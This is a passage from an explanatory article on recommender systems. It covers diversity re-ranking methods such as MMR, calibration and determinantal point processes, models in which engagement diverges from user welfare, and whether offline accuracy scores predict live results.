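| Exponential | 1 | 70% |
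| Pareto, α = 2 (a heavy tail) | 2 | 84% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 (a heavier tail) | 3 | 93% |

With uniform values, the best of ten romances already has an expected value of 91% of the maximum, and ten more raise that only to 95%, so the slots are better used for action films. With a heavy tail, another romance might be far better than anything already in the list. At α = 2, a long list needs four times as many films of a genre to double the expected value of the best one, but that value has no ceiling, so adding romances is still worthwhile. Heavy tails may be realistic for music or books, where people sometimes find a lifelong favourite, though Peng and colleagues did not measure any real distribution of values.

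These shares are limits for long lists, and the shares in short lists can be very different. Suppose a film has a 0.4 probability of satisfying a viewer who wants its genre. In a very long list, comedy and action should have equal shares whatever the viewer's tastes. But if the viewer wants comedy 90% of the time and action 10%, a fifth comedy raises the chance of at least one satisfying film by 4.7 percentage points, while a first action film raises it by 4, so a list of five should be all comedy.

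Under the same assumption, the best list of five for the 70/30 viewer has three romances and two action films, like list B. It has a 74% chance of containing at least one film that satisfies the viewer, against 65% for five romances. But its expected number of satisfying films is lower, at 1.08 against 1.40. Precision depends only on that number, so it is higher for the five romances, even though they are more likely to leave the viewer with nothing to watch.

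In this model, the best list can contain more of what people want less often. Peng and colleagues give the example of grocery shops, which devote more space to ice cream than to milk although more shoppers want milk. Shoppers will accept almost any milk but are particular about ice cream. Suppose one kind of milk satisfies 90% of the shoppers who want milk, and one kind of ice cream satisfies 20% of those who want ice cream. According to their formula, to satisfy as many shoppers as possible, a large shop should stock about ten kinds of ice cream for each kind of milk.

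### Better and worse films within a genre

Real recommenders have some idea which romances a viewer will like best, so the tenth romance on the list scores lower than the first. An action film could therefore make the list even when the system simply sorts by score. Steck checked this in *Calibrated Recommendations* with ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Among users choosing from a given genre, the most popular film was about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. A viewer who chooses romance 70% of the time and action 30% is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance. If the top films of both genres are equally popular within their genres, the tenth romance still outscores the best action film, and the ten best-scoring films are all romances.

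This result holds only narrowly, because on the same assumptions at least one action film would enter the top ten for any viewer whose share of romance was below about 68%. So sorting by score does not always give a uniform list, but it can leave out a sizeable interest entirely.

Peng and colleagues reach a similar result for long lists in which each successive film of a genre is less likely to satisfy the viewer. If the decline is moderate, the list that maximises the expected number of satisfying films gives the favourite genre more than its share of the viewer's interest. The list most likely to contain at least one satisfying film gives all genres equal space.

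Peng and colleagues prove that accuracy and diversity can conflict because of what the metric counts, even if users have no taste for variety. They do not show how much of the conflict in real services has this cause. Real viewers can be in the mood for two genres at once, and many films belong to several. Peng and colleagues found that letting viewers want two genres at once makes no difference in the case they worked out, which has two genres and films that either satisfy the viewer or don't. They also acknowledge that most of their results hold only for long lists.

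The mixed list helps only because it is uncertain what the user will want tonight. If the user were certain to want a romance, ten romances would be best. A better model of what a person wants at a given moment could therefore weaken this reason for variety within a list.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Designers usually leave the scoring model alone and add a re-ranking step rather than solve for the best list directly. According to *Finding the Right Balance* (2026), the standard procedure is *greedy*, meaning it fills one slot at a time with the item that looks best at that point and never revisits a choice.

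The best-known rule comes from search engines. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, wanted to stop search results from repeating one another. Their *maximal marginal relevance* (MMR) gives each remaining candidate $i$ the score

$$\lambda\, r_i - (1-\lambda) \max_{j \in S} \text{sim}(i,j),$$

where $r_i$ is its relevance score, $S$ is the set of items already chosen, and $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how similar two items are. Only the most similar item in $S$ matters. The candidate with the highest score takes the next slot, and the system then recalculates the scores of the rest. With $\lambda$ at 1 the rule reproduces the ordinary ranking, and with $\lambda$ at 0 it ignores relevance.

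We can define the similarity between any two of the ten candidate films from the first example as 1 if they are of the same genre and 0 otherwise.

1. The list is empty, so there is no penalty, and R1 comes first with a relevance score of 0.60.
2. R2 now scores $0.58\lambda - (1-\lambda)$, because it shares a genre with R1. A1 scores $0.48\lambda$ with no penalty. A1 wins if $1-\lambda$ is greater than $0.10\lambda$, which means a $\lambda$ below about 0.91.
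3. Both genres are now in the list, so every remaining film has the same penalty of $1-\lambda$. The penalties cancel out, and R2 wins on relevance.
4. For the same reason, R3 and R4 take the last two slots.

The result is R1, A1, R2, R3, R4. Lowering $\lambda$ further, to 0.5 or 0.1, doesn't change the list. When $\lambda$ is between 0.91 and 0.96, the action film appears lower in the list, and above 0.96 it doesn't appear at all. MMR can never produce list B from these genre labels because its penalty is the same whether the list already contains one romance or four.

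A finer measure of similarity would help by distinguishing nearly identical romances from those that only share a label. The designer could also replace the maximum with the average similarity to the items already chosen, so that the penalty for another romance grows with the number of romances in the list. With the average, any $\lambda$ below about 0.85 would give the five films in list B in this example, though in a different order.

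Choosing $\lambda$ is harder than running the procedure. Carbonell and Goldstein thought users should set it themselves, starting around 0.3 to survey a subject and moving to 0.7 to focus on part of it. Most recommenders offer no such control, so the designer has to choose one value for everyone.

Consumption constraints offer one principled way to choose it. Lim, Sanner and Guo (2016), in *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity*, considered a user who needs at least $n$ relevant results from a list. They showed that greedily maximising the chance of meeting that need leads, under simplifying assumptions, to the MMR rule with

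$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The formula sets $\lambda$ at 0.5 for someone who needs one good result and 0.9 for someone who needs nine. As in the model of Peng and colleagues, people who use more of the list should get less diversity. The derivation uses specific measures of relevance and similarity, so a designer with different measures can rely on the direction of this relationship but not on the exact values.

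### Greedy calibrated re-ranking

MMR has no target for how much of each genre to show. Calibrated re-ranking takes its target from the user's history. Steck chooses the list $L$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda) \sum_{i \in L} r_i - \lambda\, C_{KL}(L),$$

where $C_{KL}$ is the miscalibration measure from the previous section. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on calibration, so a higher value means less emphasis on relevance, the reverse of its meaning in MMR.

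The procedure is greedy again. It starts with an empty list and, for each slot, works out what the total would be with each candidate added. With $\lambda$ at 0.99, Steck's default in his experiments, the example runs like this:

1. R1 comes first, because it has the highest relevance score and a list of one romance is closer to 70:30 than a list of one action film.
2. A second romance would leave miscalibration at 1.13, while an action film reduces it to 0.08, so A1 comes next.
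3. The list is half action, which is too much, and R2 brings the mix to 67:33.
4. R3 makes it 75:25. A2 would have taken it back to 50:50.
5. R4 would make it 80:20, with a miscalibration of 0.028. A2 makes it 60:40, with 0.021, and takes the last slot.

The list now contains the same five films as list B. A2 narrowly beats R4 in the last step. R4 would win with any $\lambda$ below about 0.93 because its relevance score is higher (0.54 to 0.45). In a longer list, the procedure would add another action film whenever their share fell too far below 30%.

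Finding the best list would mean comparing every possible combination, which is impractical for large pools. Steck showed that the greedy steps are equivalent to those for a related objective with diminishing returns. For that objective, a greedy list is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest possible value, though this doesn't guarantee how much the list benefits the user.

It also assumes that people pay equal attention to every slot. In practice attention falls off down the list, so the order of the films affects the mix a viewer sees. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2023) showed in *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* that the usual proof then no longer applies. They proved new guarantees for other measures of calibration, including one that a greedy method reaches at least two-thirds of the best possible score when each item has a single genre.

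Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a service should not rely on calibration over a month, showing all romances one night and all action films another, because users notice the quality of recommendations within a single short session and may leave before the mix evens out. The model of Peng and colleagues suggests a second reason, which is that the service does not know which genre a user wants on a given night.

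### Determinantal point processes

Both of the previous methods need a separate penalty for lack of variety. A *determinantal point process* (DPP) gives the whole list a single score that combines relevance and variety. Physicists first used DPPs to describe particles that repel one another, and the same mathematics can give a list a lower score when its items are similar.

For each pair of items, calculate $L_{ij} = r_i r_j s_{ij}$, where $s_{ij}$ is their similarity and $s_{ii} = 1$. The probability of a set of items is proportional to the determinant of the table of these numbers. For two items,

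$$\det \begin{pmatrix} r_1^2 & r_1 r_2 s_{12} \\ r_1 r_2 s_{12} & r_2^2 \end{pmatrix} = r_1^2\, r_2^2\, (1 - s_{12}^2).$$

The first part grows with the relevance of the items, and the second shrinks as they become more alike. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between two romances and 0.2 between a romance and an action film. R1 and R2 then score 0.60² × 0.58² × 0.36 = 0.044, while R1 and A1 score 0.60² × 0.48² × 0.96 = 0.080. The mixed pair scores higher even though A1 has a lower relevance score than R2.

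*Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) represents each item as an arrow whose length is its relevance score and whose direction represents its content. The determinant for two items is the squared area of the parallelogram that their arrows span, and for more items it is a squared volume. It is large when the arrows are long and point in different directions, and zero when any two point the same way.

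A determinantal point process (DPP) gives a score of 0 to any set that contains an exact duplicate, whereas intra-list distance can be highest for a list that contains duplicates. A DPP therefore needs a similarity measure that can tell films of the same genre apart. If it used only genre labels, all romances would have a similarity of 1, and every list with two romances would score 0.

The system usually builds this list greedily too. It starts with the most relevant item, removes from every other arrow the part that points in the same direction as that item's arrow, and picks the item with the longest arrow left. It then repeats the process with each new choice. With the similarities above, the five slots go to R1, A1, R2, R3 and R4, as with MMR. But the penalty builds up with each romance, so R4 only just beats A2 to the fifth slot, and a sixth would go to A2.

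For years, the method was too slow for live services. In *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017) made the exact greedy procedure about 100 times faster by reusing calculations from earlier steps. On film and music data, it picked 20 items in under two milliseconds in 99% of cases. They also added a weight to control how much diversity counts, and a version for long feeds in which each item needs to differ only from those near it.

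### What variety costs in accuracy

List B has a total relevance score of 2.67, compared with 2.80 for list A, so including the two action films lowers the total by about 4.6%. The table shows every possible mix of genres in this example, using the highest-scoring films of each genre. The last two columns apply the model of Peng and colleagues to a viewer who watches one film, treating films of the same genre as interchangeable. The first of these columns uses exponentially distributed values, and the second uses a 0.4 chance that a film of the right genre satisfies the viewer.

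| Action films in the list | Total relevance score | Loss against list A | Intra-list distance | Expected best value | Chance of a satisfying film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (list A) | 2.80 | 0% | 0 | 1.60 | 65% |
| 1 | 2.76 | 1.4% | 0.4 | 1.76 | 73% |
| 2 (list B) | 2.67 | 4.6% | 0.6 | 1.73 | 74% |
| 3 | 2.53 | 9.6% | 0.6 | 1.60 | 68% |
| 4 | 2.35 | 16.1% | 0.4 | 1.33 | 54% |

The first action film lowers the list's accuracy only slightly because it replaces the weakest romance, and each further one lowers it more. Steck found a similar pattern on MovieLens when he re-ranked lists of ten films and averaged recall and miscalibration over the users in his test set. The first reductions in miscalibration lowered recall only slightly, and further reductions lowered it more.

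| Weight on calibration | Recall | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

A small weight on calibration removed almost a third of the miscalibration with no measurable loss of recall. A weight of 0.5 removed 60% of it and reduced recall by 5%, while the maximum weight reduced recall by more than half. The trade-off was milder in lists of 50, where a weight of 0.8 halved miscalibration and left recall almost unchanged. Steck suggested increasing the weight further down the list, so that the top stays close to the original ranking and the user's smaller interests appear below it.

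### Reading a frontier

Researchers often present such results as a *frontier*, a curve of the best available combinations of accuracy and diversity. One list *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In the table of film lists, list B dominates the list with three action films, which has a lower relevance score and no more diversity. The list with one action film dominates the list with four. The other three lists are on the frontier, because improving any of them on one measure means doing worse on the other.

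A frontier helps rule out bad methods. If one re-ranking procedure gives more diversity than another at every level of accuracy, there is no reason to use the other on those two measures. But the ranking of methods may differ on other data. When Chen and colleagues compared five procedures, one that aims to cover many kinds of item did best on Netflix ratings and worst on a dataset of songs.

Accuracy doesn't always fall as diversity rises. Using Netflix data, Chen and colleagues hid one film per user and measured accuracy by how high that film appeared in the user's list. The lists were most accurate when diversity had a moderate weight. If the relevance scores had been exact probabilities, sorting by them would have given the best possible accuracy, so the gain suggests that the diversity term was compensating for errors in the scores. A service with a better scoring model might not see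 this gain.

A frontier can't show which of its points is best for users. That depends on how much accuracy a user would give up for a given amount of diversity, which neither axis measures. In the last two columns of the film table, for example, the viewer is best off with one action film if values are exponential, but slightly better off with two if films simply satisfy or don't. Both lists are on the same frontier, and the relevance scores and genre labels are the same in both cases.

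Some researchers pick a point on the frontier by formula. *HiMARS* (Lotfian and Kabgani, 2026) selects the list closest to an ideal point that combines the highest accuracy and the highest diversity found on the frontier. The result can depend on how the two measures are scaled. In the film example, list B is closest on the raw numbers, but the list with one action film is closest if both measures are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 along the frontier. Neither calculation involves asking the viewer which list they prefer.

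Lotfian and Kabgani also define accuracy as the similarity between the recommended items and those the user has rated, and diversity as the lack of similarity among the recommended items. Part of the conflict between the two therefore comes from the definitions, since items that all resemble a user's history tend to resemble one another.

A ranking method can be on the frontier and still produce poor lists. In one comparison in *PreferRec* (2026), ranking by popularity gave more diverse lists of five than MMR did (0.43 against 0.39), but its hit rate was half of MMR's (0.31 against 0.62). MMR doesn't dominate popularity ranking, because it scores lower on diversity, but few users would prefer the popularity lists.

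*Finding the Right Balance* notes that metrics for recommenders often reward diversity for its own sake, so a re-ranked list can score higher whether or not anyone benefits. Adaptive methods try to learn from users' responses how much weight to give diversity, instead of fixing the weight in advance. *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (2026) reports that learning the weight on MovieLens data raised relevance by 2.5% and lowered diversity by 1.3%, because the users leaned towards popular films. But a weight learned from ratings or clicks is still fitted to a proxy for user welfare.

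An offline curve is a poor guide to how a list will perform with live users. Re-ranking with a DPP increased viewing time by 1.5% in a live test by Chen and colleagues, but *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) reports a drop of about 37% in the click rate.

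## Mathematical models of repeated use

Peng and colleagues' model covers a single evening. Over many visits, a recommender also learns from what people choose, and its lists can change what people like and what creators make. Researchers have built several models of these long-term effects to find out when engagement and user welfare diverge.

### Clicks that don't record how much

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, start from the fact that a click looks the same whether the user mildly likes an item or loves it. In their model, a system recommends two items on each visit, and the user picks one or leaves. A popular item has the same base value $V_P$ for everyone. A niche item is worth $(1-p)/p$ to a small share $p$ of users and −1 to the rest, so its average value is zero, and the rarer its fans are, the more they love it. Leaving has a base value of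 0. A random element, such as mood, shifts the value of every option on each visit, and the user takes the best one. If the two recommended items have base values $V_1$ and $V_2$, then

$$\Pr(\text{engagement}) = \frac{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}{1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}, \qquad \text{expected utility} = \ln\left(1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}\right).$$

With $V_P = 1$ and niche fans making up 1% of users, one visit works out as follows.

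| List and user | Chance of engagement | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular items, any user | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One of each, ordinary user | 75.5% | 1.41 |
| One of each, niche fan | almost 100% | 99 |

Identifying a niche fan raises that person's utility more than fiftyfold but their engagement by only 15 percentage points, because nobody can engage more than 100% of the time. The system can't identify fans in advance, so it has to test everyone, and each test lowers an ordinary user's chance of engaging by 9 points. As fans become rarer, the average gain in engagement across users shrinks towards zero, but the loss from testing remains. Besbes and colleagues prove that below some share of fans, showing only popular items maximises engagement, however much weight the platform gives to the future.

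Their alternative policy begins with one item of each type. After each visit, it updates the probability that the user is a fan, and it keeps showing the mixed list as long as that probability is at least as high as it was at the start. When fans are very rare, and therefore very keen, they almost always take the niche item, so a single refusal makes it very unlikely that the user is a fan. An ordinary user takes the niche item on a whim about 9% of the time, and so sees an average of about 1.1 mixed lists before the system switches permanently to popular items.

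The next table compares this policy with showing only popular items, when $V_P = 1$ and fans are vanishingly rare. The discount factor is the weight of each visit relative to the one before. At 0.99, the hundredth visit from now counts about 37% as much as today's.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
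| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform gives up almost no engagement because it runs the test only once and the fans benefit on every later visit. But the gain in utility is an average. At a discount factor of 0.99, the formulas imply that ordinary users, who are nearly everybody, end up about 0.3% worse off, while all of the gain goes to a tiny group that benefits enormously.

The conflict with engagement is also confined to very rare tastes. A rough calculation from the same formulas suggests that at 0.99, the mixed policy would also produce more engagement once fans exceeded about 0.6% of users. A service that ranked items by average click rate would still never show the niche item, since most people decline it. In that range, the service would fail its users by not exploring, and maximizing long-term engagement would correct the mistake.

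Besbes and colleagues also simulated a policy that needs no prior knowledge of tastes. It shows mixed lists for a fixed number of visits, then only the type the user chose more often. When tastes varied continuously instead of falling into two groups, a patient platform again lost little engagement and gained a good deal of utility, provided few users liked niche items.

The brief test depends on fans recognising what they love the first time they see it. If they need several tries, one refusal is weak evidence of their tastes. The model also has only one niche type. With a hundred niche genres to test one at a time, an ordinary user would see about 110 mixed lists. The problem most closely resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because clicks rise with value in the ordinary range but stop reflecting it at the top.

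### Tastes that change with exposure

In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the economist Samsun Knight (2026) describes a model of tastes that need several tries, in which enjoyment of a style rises with familiarity and then falls as the style goes stale. Psychologists have long reported this inverted U. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites a review in which 50 of 57 studies of musical preference had results compatible with the curve or a segment of it. This is weaker support than it seems, because a steady rise or fall counts as a segment. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) derives a similar peak for curiosity, which is greatest when the gap in a person's knowledge is of intermediate size.

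In a small invented example, a music service plays a listener one style each week. The listener's familiarity with a style rises one step each week the service plays it and falls one step each week it doesn't.

| Familiarity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

The listener has heard only rock, so rock is at 4 and jazz at 0. The service tries jazz for a week, gets a 2, and returns to rock, which settles at 3. Alternating two weeks of each style would bring enjoyment of 5 and then 8, an average of 6.5.

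Knight identifies two ways for a platform to miss this, the first of which is to judge too soon. Even designers who know the curve would choose rock if they looked only one week ahead, because it beats jazz by 3 to 2 over that period, but over two weeks jazz would win by 7 to 6. Knight observes that companies usually run A/B tests for weeks or months, whereas tastes in music develop over years.

The other is to treat taste as fixed. A service that does so takes 3 as the quality of rock and 2 as the quality of jazz, and keeps playing rock. Its forecast of 3 comes true every week. Knight calls this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which the platform's beliefs fit all the data that its own behaviour produces but are wrong about what would happen if it behaved differently. In the example, the forecasts are perfect and the listener gets less than half the enjoyment available. An offline test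 would not reveal the problem, because the log contains only weeks in which the service played the genre it rated higher.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that Knight proves such a platform's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. The platform can also end up "straddling" two bad options, playing a good item so often that people tire of it and a poor item just often enough to confirm that it is poor, without ever resting the good one for long enough.

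Random mistakes can break the pattern. Suppose the service also has a third style, worth 0, that the listener never enjoys. The service picks a style at random in some share of weeks and plays rock in the others.

| Weeks chosen at random | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 |
| 30% | 3.29 |
| 50% | 3.46 |
| 80% | 3.08 |
| 100% | 2.56 |

At 50% randomness, the listener hears rock in only two-thirds of the weeks but gets as much total enjoyment from it as when it played every week, because they get a rest from it. Jazz adds a little more enjoyment. Above 50%, the weeks wasted on the third style and on unfamiliar jazz outweigh the benefit. Knight proves that welfare follows this kind of inverted U as prediction noise increases. In Knight's simulations, which averaged 1,000 trials, noise had a larger benefit with three or more items.

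Even with noise, the best result in the table is about half of what the planned rotation achieves. The service also doesn't learn to correct its mistakes, because the data still favour rock. At 50% noise, rock averages 4.5 when played and jazz averages 2.7. Knight recommends longer evaluation periods, models that track familiarity, and deliberate exploration.

The benefit of noise depends on the assumption that exposure changes taste. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, uses a model without this effect and predicts the opposite, that better prediction raises engagement. In this model, noisy signals lead the platform to recommend the most popular title to people who would prefer another one, and some of them then watch nothing.

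How exposure changes taste also matters. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) compares several psychological effects in simulation. With hedonic adaptation alone, where people drift back to a baseline, preferences end up in the same place whatever the system recommends. With operant conditioning, where recent rewards strengthen or weaken a preference, tastes swing back and forth, and systems optimized more strongly for engagement cause wider swings. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that people infer their preferences from what they have consumed, so a designed feed can make them slower to discover what they like.

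Knight used no listening data. The main example is hip-hop, which Knight suggests might never have taken off if an algorithm had briefly tested it on disco fans in 1978. But hip-hop also struggled for years under human gatekeepers, so it is unclear whether an algorithm would have been worse. The platform's error in Knight's model is an example of causal Goodhart. Familiarity raised engagement, so the platform supplied more of the same, which lowered enjoyment once familiarity passed the level at which enjoyment peaks.

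### Impulse and considered preference

People may also choose things that they don't want even at the time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a social media feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A host who refills the bowl because it is empty may not be helping the guests. The platform in their model also means well, and its mistakes come only from treating behaviour as evidence of what people want.

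A user views a stream of items. While the user's considered self still wants more, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average, and after that it is worth nothing. The considered self wants to continue after each item with probability $q$, which the researchers call the *span* of the content. With probability $p$, its *moreishness*, an item appeals to impulse and the user goes straight to the next one without thinking. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth $W$. The expected number of items viewed $T$ and the user's expected utility $S$ are then

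$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the extra items viewed on impulse. If $E[S]$ is negative, the considered self stays away from the service, and both values are 0.

Take $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, and suppose the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

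| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement always peaks at the point where utility reaches zero. A slight further increase in moreishness makes the most engaged users quit. The platform could also have lengthened sessions from 5 items to 9 by raising the span to 8/9 and leaving moreishness at 0, which would have raised utility from 10 to 18. An A/B test that measured only session length would give the same result for both changes.

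Gripping items may also be more enjoyable, so moreish content isn't always bad. If $\bar v$ rises from 3 by the same amount as $p$, utility is highest at a moreishness of about 0.55, while engagement keeps rising until moreishness reaches about 0.94, where utility is again zero. This fall in utility as engagement rises is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the two objectives can conflict for only two reasons. Either the most engaging content is more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span but less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. On a service where no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result possible.

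The model can also estimate the benefit of interruptions. Suppose moreishness is 0.9, and a break replaces one item in five. The break has no value, no pull and no effect on how much more the user wants. Because a random mixture of sources behaves like their average, sessions shorten from 14 items to about 9, and utility rises from 1 to about 6. If moreishness were 0, the same breaks would only waste people's time.

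These results assume that users know how a visit will turn out on average and stay away if it will leave them worse off. People who underestimate their own impulsiveness would keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off, so the harm could be greater than in the model. The model also assumes that items are alike on average throughout a session and that anything viewed after the considered self has had enough is worthless. If people sometimes come across something good after that point, the second assumption makes impulse viewing look worse than it is.

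### Creators who respond to the ranking

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, add creators who adapt to whatever the platform rewards. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming, such as clickbait or deliberately offensive posts. In their simplest version,

$$\text{engagement} = \text{quality} + \text{gaming}, \qquad \text{user utility} = \text{quality} - \frac{\text{gaming}}{t} + a.$$

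Here $t$ is the user's tolerance for gaming and $a$ is the value of a post that took no effort. Gaming takes the creator less effort than quality does. The platform discards any post with negative utility for the user and recommends the most engaging of the rest. Creators gain only by being recommended.

Suppose gaming takes no effort. If users have $t = 1$ and $a = 1$, a creator who invests 0.5 in quality can add 1.5 of gaming before users would rather leave. Rivals will do the same, so competition drives users' utility to zero. If the platform instead picked at random among acceptable posts, creators would gain nothing from engagement. They would invest in neither quality nor gaming, and users would get a utility of 1 from the resulting posts.

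Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendation always does better for users than engagement ranking when they all have the same tolerance and $a$ is positive. When $a$ is zero or negative, neither system gives users any benefit. With two groups of users, either system can do better. In a version of the model based on watch time, they construct cases where engagement ranking does better when the groups have fairly similar tolerance, and cases where it does worse when their tolerances are far apart. A post that gives the less tolerant group exactly zero benefit can still benefit the other group.

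Random recommendation does better here because it removes the reason to compete. It also removes the reward for quality, so its advantage depends on people finding posts worthwhile even when they took no effort to make. That may be true of friends' holiday photos but not of investigative journalism. The recommendations are also not completely random, because the platform first filters out everything the user would reject.

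Ranking by quality would be even better for users, if a platform could measure quality. When users differ widely in tolerance, it can also produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, because creators who seek engagement then split the audience into small groups and invest little in any of them.

The model also predicts that users with equal tolerance consume higher-quality posts when gaming is easier, since creators then waste less effort on it. Immorlica and colleagues take this as a reason for platforms to publish their ranking formulas. But quality isn't the same as utility in their model. When gaming takes no effort, posts are as high in quality as they would be if platforms ranked by quality, but the gaming in them cancels the whole benefit to users.

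The researchers tested one of the model's predictions, that gaming and quality are positively correlated, on survey data in which 1,730 Twitter users rated posts from their own feeds. Angrier posts had more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality because anger itself may attract them, and the test doesn't show whether random recommendation would make anyone better off. The model is still a clear theoretical example of adversarial Goodhart.

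### Errors with heavy tails

A proxy has some error even without impulsive users or creators who game it, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out when that error alone makes strong optimisation harmful. They write the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, $M = G + \xi$, and study the value of $G$ among the items with the highest $M$.

If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, choosing higher-scoring items keeps improving the goal, though by less and less. Suppose instead that the goal is bounded and the error follows a *power law*, a distribution in which huge values are rare but far more common than under a normal one. As selection becomes stricter, the goal then improves at first but later falls back to the level that random selection would give.

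The reason is that an extreme score is then mostly error. Suppose an item's true value lies between 0 and 1, and look only at items that score at least $m$. For an error distribution with exponent $\beta$, the average score of those with true value $g$ is

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

when $m$ is large enough. With $m = 10$ and $\beta = 4$, worthless items that pass the threshold average 15, and the best possible items average 14.5. Worthless items need a larger error to get in, and with a power law, a larger error tends to overshoot by more. A system that sorts these items by score would therefore tend to put the worse ones on top.

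A high correlation between measure and goal gives little protection when the error is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with such error and a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal error and a correlation of 0.99, their formula allows selection down to roughly one item in 50 billion. A streaming service that picks ten films out of 10,000 selects the top 0.1%, so the shape of the error distribution could matter more to it than the correlation.

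Item value can also have a heavy-tailed distribution. If its tail is heavier than the error's, most of the highest-scoring items really are exceptional, and the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. Regressional error, usually the mildest kind in Goodhart's law, is therefore dangerous only when extreme errors are more common than exceptional items.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that adjusts to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have consumed. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated the drift. These scores had a correlation of 0.8 with scores on the true goal, but the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version available.

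The size of that gap depends heavily on the scoring formula, which gives 100,000 points for a perfect match in one round but only about 100 for a miss of 0.1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. Most of their theorems also assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. If the error has a heavier tail for worse items, as it might for addictive ones, the harm has no limit in theory.

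### From a possible gap to its size

In these models, engagement and welfare can diverge for several independent reasons, even when a platform's operators mean well and its predictions are perfect. The two stay close under some conditions, such as when content has little moreishness or when users' tastes are fixed and the operators already know them.

These models can't show how large the gap is on any real service. For example, the 53% gain in the model of Besbes and colleagues depends on their setting the value of popular items to 1. For a very patient platform, their formula gives a gain of 54% at that value, 36% at a value of 2 and 27% at 3. None of these values comes from data, and the model's zero point for utility is also arbitrary.

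The models also imply different remedies. More random recommendations would help Knight's listeners, hurt Netflix viewers with fixed tastes, and make no lasting difference to people who always return to a baseline. Which model fits a given audience depends on three things that click logs don't record directly: how fast its tastes change, how many people have unusual tastes, and how much of their viewing they regret.

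## Do offline accuracy scores predict live results?

Researchers can directly test one step in the chain of proxies: whether offline accuracy predicts live engagement. They score several recommenders on stored data, show the same recommenders' lists to real users, and check whether the recommenders rank in the same order. Few have done so, and their results range from a complete reversal of the order to close agreement.

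### What the log leaves out

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) points out that a news site can learn whether a reader would click an article only by displaying it. If the old recommender mostly displayed crime stories, the logged clicks will mostly be on crime stories, and a new system that also ranks crime stories highly will score well. Popular items have the same advantage, since people come across them on home pages, in adverts and through friends.

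Suppose an online bookshop has 100 customers and puts one bestseller on its home page. Everyone sees it and 40 people buy it. Each customer would also buy one lesser-known book if they saw it, but only 10 of them come across theirs. The shop tests two recommenders that each suggest one book per customer. The first suggests the bestseller to everyone. The second looks for each customer's lesser-known book and gets it right half the time.

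| | Bestseller for everyone | Personal suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Hits among logged purchases | 40 | 5 |
| Live: customers who buy the suggested book | 40 | 50 |
| Live: sales the shop would not have made anyway | 0 | 45 |

The bestseller scores eight times as high as the personal suggestions in the offline test, because 45 of the 50 good personal suggestions are books that the customers never saw, and the test counts them as misses. The personal suggestions lead to more purchases in live use, and their lead is much larger if we count only purchases that the recommender caused.

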